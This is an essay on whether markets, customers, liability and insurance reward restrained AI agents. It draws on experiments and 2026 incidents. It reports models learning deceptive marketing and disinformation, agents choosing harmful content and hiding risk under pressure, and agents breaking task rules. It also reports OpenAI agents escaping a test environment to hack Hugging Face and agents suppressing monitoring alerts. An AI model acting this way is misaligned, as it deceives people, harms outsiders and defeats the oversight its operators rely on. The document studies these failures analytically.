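The paper's summary reports a 6.3 percent rise in sales with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent rise in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The two figures in each pair are measured differently. The gains are percentage points above an even split in contests with the untrained model, so 6.3 means that simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3 percent of the time. The rises in deception are relative to low starting rates. For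 sales and elections, the summary also takes the gain from one trained model and the deception from another. The pairs therefore don't show how much deception comes with a given gain. The table below lists each trained model's gains and deception together.

| Task | Model and method | Gain in win rate | False or misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 points | 2.28% to 2.41% |
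| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 points | 0.91% to 1.43% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 points | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 points | 1.66% to 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 points | 7.78% to 5.53% |

Deception tended to rise with training, increasing in nine of ten comparisons across both models and all five kinds of harm. But lying can't explain most of the gain in sales. In every 1,000 pitches, the Llama model wrote about 1.3 more misleading ones than before and won about 63 more contests than an even split would give it. Even if each extra misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a win, that would account for only 2 percent of the improvement, provided GPT-4o's check caught most of them. The Qwen model became more misleading about products but gained almost no sales. On social media, the same calculation shows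 that additional false posts could account for up to about two-fifths of Qwen's gain, while Llama gained readers and became more accurate.

So most of what these models learned about selling was probably honest persuasion, and they picked up the falsehoods along with it, just as accuracy disappeared along with long answers in the simulated token market. A firm that filtered out the false pitches would lose very little, but the simulated customers wouldn't reward it much, because they never received the product and so couldn't return it, complain or shop elsewhere next time. El and Zou checked part of the result on real people, who preferred a trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. That confirms the descriptions were persuasive, but these participants weren't buying anything either.

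### A market where harm is a bad bet

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which misconduct can be penalized. Each agent reads about a real viral event, picks one of several memes about it and posts it to an online community to earn karma, a score based on upvotes. Some memes are harmful, meaning they contain slurs, mock a disability, present invented claims as fact or call for violence. The instructions warn that moderators may remove harmful posts. In the high-pressure version, an agent must also reach a karma target or lose its place in the simulation.

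All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by 14.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39 to 61 percent. To find the cause, Sakib and colleagues varied the parts of the instructions separately in three of the models. Telling the models to pursue karma aggressively, using threatening language, or setting a higher target made no clear difference. A rule that eliminated agents below the target raised harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 percent, even when the wording was calm. A market that removes unprofitable agents could therefore make the survivors less careful if they know they can be removed. A deployer could avoid some of this effect by not telling the agents.

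Pressure also made the agents less open. Under normal conditions, GPT-5.1 mentioned some harm or risk every time it picked a harmful meme, but under pressure it did so 43 percent of the time. An owner who checks an agent's stated reasoning would get less warning as the agent's behaviour got worse.

In a tournament among all ten models, the three that chose harmful memes least often (22 to 23 percent of the time) took the top three places. The two that chose them most often (88 and 92 percent) came last. Sakib and colleagues conclude that ethical agents win. However, they had set the payoffs so that harmful memes would lose on average. In the best-matched community, a harmless meme earns 6 times its base karma. A harmful one also earns 6 times its base if it stays up, but costs 4 times its base if moderators remove it, which happens with probability d. With the average base values of 757 for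 the funniest harmless memes and 850 for harmful ones:

harmless meme: 6 × 757 = 4,542

harmful meme: (1 − d) × 6 × 850 − d × 4 × 850 = 5,100 − 8,500d

The harmful meme earns more on average than the harmless one only if d is below about 6.6 percent. Sakib and colleagues set d at 30 percent, where the harmful meme earns an average of 2,550, a little over half as much as the harmless one. Their own event-by-event calculation puts the typical break-even at about 9 percent. The same agents might well have ranked differently in a market with lax moderators.

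The ten models also differ in ability. The top three earners were the large Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the bottom two were small Gemma models. In the middle of the ranking, earnings didn't track how often a model chose harm. Mistral Large came fourth with 50 percent harmful choices, ahead of two models with 29 percent. Qwen3-32B, at 63 percent, earned slightly more than the smaller Qwen3-8B, at 46 percent.

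Sakib and colleagues made one comparison that holds ability roughly constant. They replaced the results of each agent's harmful choices with that agent's average result from the funniest harmless memes, and nine of the ten would have earned more. This fairly answers the objection about ability, but the outcome mostly follows from the payoffs. When the models played alone, the link between harm and earnings was weaker. Under pressure, all ten chose more harmful memes, yet four earned more than before. Luck with the moderators probably helped. The larger Gemma model posted more harmful memes under pressure, but moderators removed 18 percent of its posts, down from 31 percent.

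Harmful choices also didn't fall when Sakib and colleagues raised the announced removal rate from 30 to 50 percent. They report that agents chose harm 63 percent of the time after a removal and 35 percent of the time after a clean round, and say that punishment fails to deter. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the agents with the most removals are largely the ones that choose harmful memes anyway. But the test with the higher removal rate also suggests that punishment didn't deter them. In this market, penalties took karma from harmful agents without changing how they behaved. Selection would still work against harmful agents if owners replaced the agents that lost.

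### Rules that block the task

In MemeEconomy, an agent can always find a harmless meme that pays well. But an impact penalty matters most when the careful option is worse for the user. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) studied something closer to that. The paper uses "agentic pressure" to mean the conflict an agent faces when it finds, partway through a job, that it can't finish within the rules. In one example, an agent must get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without booking a flight. It learns that the fastest train arrives five hours late and books a flight as an exception.

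Under high pressure, GPT-4o's rule compliance rate fell from 71 to 55 percent while its success rate rose from 61 to 69 percent. Asking it to check its plan for violations first didn't help. Jiang and Tang interpret this as agents trading safety for success, but only two of the five models they tested succeeded more often under pressure, and the other, Llama-3-70B, gained just 2 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke more rules under pressure and also succeeded less often.

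The success rate ignored violations, so an agent that broke a rule and reached the goal counted as fully successful, even if it was caught. On impossible tasks, an agent could also succeed by explaining why it had to refuse. For harm to strangers, this lack of a penalty may be more realistic than MemeEconomy's moderators, who notice nearly a third of harmful posts.

### What decides the winner

Ability accounts for more of these results than conduct does. A model that pays $9,000 to a scammer will lose to one that doesn't, however honest either is, and Fable 5's schemes didn't make up for whatever else it did badly. Firms that compare whole models will therefore often buy a well-behaved one because it is better at the job. This protects good conduct somewhat while models differ widely in skill, but less once several developers sell models of similar ability.

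Between equally able agents, the answer depends on what misconduct costs the agent that commits it. Suppose a dishonest act gains g if nobody catches it and loses l if somebody does, compared with acting honestly. It pays when:

(1 − d) × g > d × l

where d is again the chance of getting caught. For the average memes, g is 558 and l is 7,942, so even a small chance of removal makes honesty the better policy. If l equals g, cheating pays until the chance of getting caught reaches one half. If an agent withholds a refund and, when caught, merely has to pay it, then l is zero and cheating pays at any d below 1. MemeEconomy and the Tokyo example reach different verdicts on rule-breaking largely because their designers chose different values for l.

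An impact-penalized agent would probably give up more than the honest agents in these studies did, since attainable utility preservation discourages even fair ways of gaining power. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a customer that relied on it for stock, which Andon Labs describes as power-seeking. The penalty would have discouraged that plan even if Fable 5 had carried it out honestly. However, even a heavy impact penalty might not stop an agent from telling lies that change little in the world.

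A direct test would be to put copies of one model into a market like the Arena, with different penalty weights but otherwise identical instructions. Some profitable actions would have to harm someone who neither buys nor sells there, such as a neighbour whose pavement the delivery vans block. Researchers could then raise d and l step by step and record the values at which copies with a penalty start to earn as much as those without one.

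## Do customers reward cautious agents?

The simulated customers in most of these experiments could do little about an agent that had treated them badly. Real customers can cancel a subscription, warn their colleagues or never give the agent important work. If enough of them do, a restrained agent could outsell an unconstrained one even though it does each job slightly worse. Premise 5 would then be false even without action by courts or governments.

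This argument is most persuasive when it concerns how much work customers hand over. Suppose a firm has 100 jobs a month that an agent could do, each worth $10. It gives an unconstrained agent, which might delete files or overspend, only the 40 jobs where mistakes are easy to undo. It gives a restrained agent 80. If the impact penalty lowers the value of each job by 10 percent, the restrained agent still produces $720 a month, compared with $400 for the unconstrained one. The penalty would have to halve the value of each job for the two agents to produce the same value. In this example, caution expands the market for agents, and the careful developer gets the extra business.

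The example assumes that the firm knows which agent is careful and that a careless one would harm the firm itself. Both assumptions are often false.

### Paying for care that buyers can't see

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) why sellers may earn nothing for quality that buyers can't observe. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a bad one (a lemon), but the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then don't sell, which lowers the average quality and pushes the price down further.

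Developers of careful agents can have the same problem. Suppose a careful agent costs its developer 7 a month to run and a careless one costs 5. Buyers who could tell them apart would pay up to 10 for the careful agent and 6 for the careless one. If they can't, and half the agents on sale are careful, they will pay about 8 for either. The careful developer then makes 1 and the careless developer makes 3, so developers have a reason to stop taking care. Once fewer than a quarter of the agents are careful, the price drops below 7 and careful developers lose money. The market ends up with only careless agents, each worth 1 more than it costs, even though a careful agent would be worth 3 more than it costs.

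Repeat business can keep sellers from cutting quality. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) showed that a seller will keep its quality up if it charges enough above cost that it would lose more from customers leaving than it would save by cutting corners. Carl Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) treated that margin as the return on an investment, because a new seller must supply good quality at low prices until buyers believe in it. A startup with a restrained agent would have to survive that period of low prices.

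A simple version of the model shows when reputation is enough. Let k be what a developer saves each month by being careless, d the chance each month that buyers find out, i the monthly interest rate and m the developer's margin above cost. A developer who turns careless gains k now, but with probability d loses all its future margins, which are worth m/i today. It stays careful if:

d × m / i ≥ k, which means m ≥ k × i / d

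Competition pushes the price of careless agents down to their cost, so a careful agent costs the buyer k + m more. If v is the extra amount that care is worth to the buyer, the careful agent sells when:

v ≥ k × (1 + i / d)

In the example, v is 4 and k is 2. With an interest rate of 1 percent a month and a 10 percent chance of discovery, the right-hand side is 2.2, so buyers will pay for care. At a 1 percent chance of discovery it is 4, the most that buyers will pay. If the chance of discovery is any lower, careful agents can't survive on reputation even though buyers want them. The formula also assumes that every customer leaves once the carelessness is discovered, which is optimistic for software that a firm has built its routines around.

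v and d are both likely to be high when an agent harms its user, because a missing database, for example, is expensive and hard to overlook. When the agent harms anyone else, v is only what the buyer would pay to spare a stranger, and the buyer may never hear about the damage.

### What users of coding agents choose

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer, provide some of the best evidence of how much restraint customers choose when they can set it themselves. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and users of its agent, Claude Code, average 20 hours a week with it.

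By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default purposefully conservative and says it stopped users from starting a large task and walking away. Users could instead skip the checks altogether by choosing a setting with "dangerously" in its name.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. About 62 percent of users had either tried that setting or told the agent to stop asking about commands. When Claude Code did ask about a single action, users approved it 97 percent of the time, but they rejected 39 percent of its plans for whole tasks.

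Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined how users' supervision of agents changes with experience. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with 750 or more. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 percent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes experienced users as letting the agent work alone for longer and stepping in when something seems unusual.

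The same numbers would appear whether people gave an agent more freedom because it had served them well, as a supporter of the trust argument would say, or switched off a slow safeguard because they had grown tired of it. People who had a bad experience early on are also less likely to reach their 750th session. Separating these explanations would require comparing users of a careful agent with users of a careless one, but the study covered only Anthropic's own users.

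Later events support the trust argument better. In August 2026 Anthropic made a different form of restraint the default for Claude Code on most of its subscription plans. An automated check now blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, and lets the rest go ahead. This check is a guardrail, not an impact penalty. It takes some extra computing, which Anthropic stopped charging those subscribers for. One customer, the software company Gusto, adopted it because constant prompts had been pushing its engineers to turn off the checks entirely. So customers who had rejected a time-consuming restraint accepted one that took up little of their time. This account comes from an Anthropic article promoting the feature.

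The restraint on sale here mainly protects the customer. In Anthropic's three examples from inside the company, the check stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public site, shutting down company training jobs that were using hundreds of processors, and creating an account with far too much access. Each action would have harmed Anthropic, the deployer. Anthropic's severity scale also uses the leak of a company's entire source code as its example of the worst kind of harm. These examples are a reasonable clue to what Anthropic thinks its customers will pay for.

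Even users with something to lose may not notice an agent's carelessness before it hurts them. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 refused it, and refusals became rarer as sessions went on. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer with a real project.

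Actual damage is much easier to notice. In July 2025 an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he told it to change nothing. He described the incident publicly, and within days Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones. The reputation model predicts this kind of response when the victim is a paying customer with an audience. It also predicts that developers will drop limits their customers dislike. Some large customers do want fewer limits, as the US Defense Department did in its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Anthropic's models.

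### Robotaxis as a market test

Robotaxis are the closest real market to the one in the argument, although no robotaxi company has said that its cars run with an impact penalty. A robotaxi carries a paying passenger past thousands of people who aren't its customers, whereas a coding agent seldom encounters strangers. Robotaxis also compete with human drivers who often roll through stop signs.

The most famous failure provides little evidence about customers, because a regulator acted before anyone could find out whether passengers would stay away from a company whose car had injured somebody else. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor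 Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise then halted its driverless service across the country. General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept its permits and grew. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week by March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report. By December 2024, robotaxis had already matched Lyft's share of the San Francisco ride-hailing market, according to Contrary Research. Waymo says its cars have 91 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a reporter said that some passengers prefer the cars because they don't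 have to worry about a distracted driver. Waymo also has the repeat customers that a reputation depends on, and it now sells its most frequent riders a subscription for $29.99 a month, as Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*.

A company known for careful driving can win customers from less careful rivals, but Waymo hasn't yet shown that it can do so at a profit. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion, but the Alphabet division that contains it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). A careful company without a rich parent company might not have lasted long enough to build the same reputation.

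Waymo also became less cautious as it grew. In June 2025, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) described Waymo cars starting to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. By that December, the Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) had collected accounts of an illegal U-turn and of lane changes without a signal. Waymo said it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, but confirmed that it had been making them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said this was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco".

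Jennifer Jeffries, whom Bindley interviewed, had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymo cars. She used to avoid them for trips downtown because they got stuck behind double-parked vehicles, but now she takes them there. Marc Schreiber, another interviewee, was crossing a street on foot when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it, and he preferred the old style. The change helped Jeffries, who buys rides, at the expense of Schreiber, who appears in the story only as a pedestrian. This illustrates premise 3 on a small scale, since the cautious version was losing a customer's downtown trips and the developer responded by making it less cautious.

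But less caution doesn't always mean more harm to outsiders. Ludwick said that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive, and a taxi that waits for several minutes behind a delivery van also delays everyone behind it. A good impact measure would count that delay. Recent figures also don't show an increase in collisions as the cars became more assertive. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) analyzed data from California's public utilities regulator and found 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest rate in seven quarters. That count includes every contact, however minor, but not near misses like Schreiber's.

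Hubbard's figures also suggest roughly how many rides a company can lose by restricting its service. Waymo stopped using freeways in California for more than two months and began to return to them at the end of July. Its weekly rides in the state fell from a peak of about 330,000 in April to an average of about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to about 357,000 in September. The pause may not explain the whole drop, but if it explains most of it, the restriction temporarily reduced Waymo's weekly rides in the state by roughly an eighth.

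Passengers barely consider effects that are spread over many people when they choose a ride. In California that quarter, 47.9 percent of the miles Waymo drove had no passenger aboard, and those cars take up road space that other people need. Waymo has a financial reason to cut these empty miles, but riders don't see them. In Los Angeles, ride-hailing drivers have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to data described in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). Other factors may have contributed to that, and cheaper or safer travel may be worth the loss, but passengers have kept buying more rides either way.

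Licensing makes it hard to say how much of Waymo's remaining caution comes from its customers. In August 2026 the same California regulator approved a large expansion of its service, and a company that expects to need such approvals has a strong reason to avoid crashes whatever its passengers think. Enforcement was weaker for small offences. Police in San Bruno stopped the car that had made the illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket, because California law at the time didn't let them cite a car without a driver. Waymo's cars became more assertive in ways that neither passengers nor the police penalized.

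Passengers and pedestrians also share an interest in avoiding crashes, since a car that hits someone may injure the person inside it too. A passenger who pays for a safer car therefore gives the people outside some protection as well. Users of software agents usually share no such interest with strangers. A booking agent, for example, can flood a hotel with messages without any risk to the traveller it works for.

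### Will buyers pay to spare a stranger?

Some people will pay extra to protect others even when they gain nothing from it. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) describes a laboratory market in which firms could make a product cheaply and harm third parties, or spend more and reduce the harm. In Switzerland, many buyers and sellers consistently avoided the harmful product, and the responsible one sold at a higher price. This generally held when sellers faced more competition or buyers had less information. In a repeat of the experiment in China, harmful production was much more common, although Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others when choosing outside the market. In both countries, people showed less concern as buyers than in a comparable choice made alone.

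*Morals and Markets* (2013), by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, reports an earlier and better-known experiment that found a larger effect of that kind. Participants could take money in exchange for the death of a laboratory mouse. Of those who decided alone, 46 percent accepted 10 euros, while 72 percent of those who bargained with a buyer agreed to a deal at that price or less. The two experiments are compatible, because a market can weaken people's concern for outsiders and still leave enough of it to support a responsible product.

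Some buyers would probably pay for an impact penalty that protects strangers, if they understood what it did. Their demand would keep some restrained agents on the market, but strangers would still be exposed to every agent that other buyers use. The share of buyers willing to pay might grow as incomes rise. In a related experiment, Bartling, Valero and Weber found that raising buyers' incomes increased the share of responsible purchases, which supports Shleifer's hope that richer societies spend more on ethical conduct.

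*On the scope of externalities in experimental markets* (2019) used the same kind of market to test whether buyers and sellers care less about harm when it is spread so thinly that no single victim loses much. In some sessions the harm fell on one person, and in others it was divided among many. Buyers and sellers were almost as willing to avoid the divided harm as the concentrated harm. This is evidence against the view that nobody will pay to prevent diffuse harm, though harm divided among participants in a laboratory is very different from harm spread over a country and many years.

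If v is about the same for both kinds of harm, the difference between them must come mostly from d, the chance that buyers find out. Suppose v, the value a buyer places on protecting strangers, is 2.5, carelessness saves the developer 2, and the interest rate is again 1 percent a month. A neighbour with a broken vase can complain to the robot's owner or post a video. If that gives buyers a 10 percent chance each month of learning that the robot is careless, v has to be at least 2.2 for the careful robot to sell, so it sells. If the neighbour usually keeps quiet and the chance is 2 percent, v has to be at least 3, so the careful robot doesn't sell. For a diffuse harm that buyers have a 0.1 percent chance each month of tracing to a particular agent, v has to be at least 22, which is far more than these buyers would pay.

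If an outside audit raised the chance of discovering diffuse harm to 5 percent, the required value would fall to 2.4, and the careful agent would sell again, but only barely. Someone would have to pay for the audit, and the people who would gain the most from it are those harmed, most of whom aren't customers.

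## Do liability and insurance make caution pay?

People harmed by an agent can sue its developer or deployer even if they were never customers of either. Liability could therefore protect strangers whom customers overlook, and insurance could make careless agents more expensive to run before they hurt anyone. How well this works depends mostly on how likely a firm is to have to pay and how much it can pay.

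### When carelessness stops paying

Suppose a firm gains G by running its agents without an impact penalty, and the agents may then cause harm of H. Let p be the chance that this happens and a court makes the firm pay, and A the most the firm could pay before going bankrupt. If the firm cares only about profit, it will run unconstrained agents when:

G > p × (H or A, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a firm gains $1 million (G) by dropping its agent's impact penalty, but doing so might cause $50 million in harm (H). A firm that could pay for all the harm breaks even when the chance of harm (p) is 2 percent, and any higher chance deters it. A firm that could pay only $20 million breaks even at 5 percent. If the real chance is 3 percent, the richer firm keeps the penalty and the poorer one drops it, although their agents would do the same damage.

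*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses firms like the second one. A party is judgment-proof when it can't pay everything a court says it owes. Such parties take too little care, and Shavell (2005) adds that they engage in harmful activities too often. Suppose a job would earn either firm $800,000 but carries a 2 percent chance of having to pay for the $50 million harm. The expected damage is $1 million, so the job does more harm than good. The rich firm turns it down, but the poor firm accepts because it expects to lose only $400,000.

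Competition adds to the problem because a poorer firm can charge less. If an unconstrained firm has a 3 percent chance of paying, liability costs it $1.5 million on average when it has ample funds, but only $600,000 when it has $20 million. A wealthy company may be able to get the same advantage by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary that owns very little.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates this problem from that of the "disappearing defendant", who could pay but avoids being sued. If a rich firm faces only a 1 percent chance of paying, a court can restore its incentive to be careful by doubling the damages to $100 million. But higher damages make no difference to a firm that loses everything it owns at $20 million.

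### When the firm itself may not survive

Some accidents harm the deployer directly, for example when an agent destroys records its owner needs to stay in business. Suppose restrained firms grow 5 percent a year and unconstrained firms grow 10 percent, but each unconstrained firm has a 2 percent yearly chance of ruin. As a group, the unconstrained firms still grow 7.8 percent a year (1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078), faster than the restrained firms. They grow more slowly only when the yearly risk of ruin exceeds 1 − 1.05/1.10, or about 4.5 percent.

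A 2 percent yearly risk is serious for any one firm, since about a third of the unconstrained firms would be gone within 20 years. Their founders and staff might well prefer restraint. But an investor with shares in a hundred such firms earns roughly the average return, which is higher for unconstrained firms than for constrained ones. Investors can therefore keep funding unconstrained firms even as many of those firms fail.

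At these rates, unconstrained firms would take about 175 years to grow from 1 percent of the market to half, compared with 99 years if there were no risk of ruin. Imitation would therefore probably matter much more than growth. The calculation assumes that the firms fail independently. If the unconstrained firms all ran the same AI model and a single flaw could ruin them together, one bad year might leave only restrained firms in business.

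### What victims can claim

The law has mostly moved towards making firms pay for what their AI systems do. An early ruling was *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt booked a flight relying on the airline's chatbot, which had wrongly indicated that passengers could apply for the bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity (Law360, *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*, 2024). The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, 2024).

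The airline would have to lose more than 1,500 such cases before they cost it C$1 million. Moffatt was also a customer with a receipt and a record of what the chatbot told him, evidence that a stranger harmed by a booking agent would usually lack.

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted" and gives January 1, 2026 as the law's effective date.

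California Civil Code section 1714.46, which AB 316 created, still allows a defendant to present evidence about causation and foreseeability. A developer could therefore argue that it had no reason to expect the accident that an impact penalty would have prevented. But this defence weakens as accidents accumulate, because earlier break-ins make another one easier to foresee.

The European Union (2024) has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which extends no-fault liability for defective products to software. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not show that its maker was careless. According to the law firm Reed Smith, makers can't escape this liability by contract, a missing security update can count as a defect, and in some circumstances courts will presume part of the victim's case unless the company disproves it. These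 rules should raise p for harm to identifiable third parties, including ones who never used the agent.

The directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) clarified. The previous directive still covers earlier products, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The new directive entitles individuals to compensation for injury and for damage to private property or data. A company whose servers an agent breaks into therefore cannot claim under it, nor can a hotel that loses business because an agent floods its booking desk.

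Companies can still sue under other laws, and the sums can be large. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI-written search summary falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, describes the complaint's claim that customers cancelled their contracts after reading the summary, which cost the company $25 million in sales in 2024. Wolf River is an outsider, but it can point to lost contracts and a single company to blame.

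### Who paid for the break-ins of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to a lawsuit described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), the agents broke in to get data that would help them score better on the test. If so, the attack was a side effect of pursuing a task. No known test has shown whether an impact penalty would have stopped these agents.

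There were other cases. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over 'rogue' AI agents* lists several:

- An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government health-statistics portal. OpenAI said the agent reached no personal health data.
- Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organizations.
- A Meta model hacked another company during a test. Meta attributed this to a mistake by the outside firm running it.

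In October an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia, Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported.

No victim of these incidents is known to have been paid. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). A week later, Delangue said only that the two companies were having good talks. According to iXBT's *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), he did not want to sue and said that his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for long litigation against the largest AI developers.

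This is evidence that p is small. Hugging Face knew who had attacked it, OpenAI had admitted it, and the industry was watching. A victim with a weaker case and less money would be even less likely to sue. But Hugging Face might have gained more from cooperating with OpenAI than from winning in court, and many victims have no such relationship to protect.

On September 29 a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California law, citing AB 316. It asks the court to bar OpenAI, and the agents it builds, from accessing computer systems without authorization, and does not seek damages. Such an order would work like a guardrail. To establish standing, the group argued that the attack had forced it to divert staff and money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

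California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a suit on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. This anticipates the defence that the attack was unforeseeable. OpenAI's spokesman responded that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

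The civil penalties might be too small to deter anyone. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint names two OpenAI entities and cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing. If a court held both entities liable for one violation per incident, the penalties for 80 incidents would total $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, they would total $3.5 million, still a small fraction of what Delangue asked for. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, which could cost far more. No court had ruled on these claims when the suit was reported.

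The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began looking into AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the July attack. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records of safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when an agent they instructed in a security test hacks somebody.

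The FTC did not say whether it had found any violation when it confirmed the investigation, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). The FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers, so it is better suited to misleading safety claims than to damage to a third party's servers.

OpenAI restricted its agents before any court ordered it to. It paused some training and said it was adding stronger controls on agents and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, but so may bad publicity and OpenAI's alarm at what its agents had done. Despite these restrictions, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

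### Insurers retreat from AI

Requiring insurance could in principle solve the judgment-proof problem, because a poor firm that must insure itself for the full harm has to pay for the risk in advance. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that such a requirement tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, but weakens it when they can't.

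Suppose an impact penalty costs a firm with $20 million of assets $1 million a year, and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million judgment from 5 percent to 1 percent. Without insurance, the firm can lose only its assets, so the penalty saves it 4 percent of $20 million, or $800,000, and the firm drops it. With full insurance from a company that can see how the firm's agents behave, the fair premium is $2.5 million without the penalty and $500,000 with it, so the firm saves $2 million in premiums by keeping the penalty. If the insurer can't tell the difference, the premium is the same either way, and the firm has no financial reason to keep the penalty.

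Compulsory insurance can also keep poor firms out of worthwhile activities. A startup with well-restrained agents might be kept out if no insurer had enough data to offer it a fair price.

In practice, many insurers are withdrawing. For years, ordinary business policies covered AI accidents because they didn't mention AI. In January 2026, Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced forms that let them exclude generative AI. One form, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. These are the claims that outsiders typically bring. The insurer WR Berkley proposed wording that would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI but said it had no immediate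 plans to do so.

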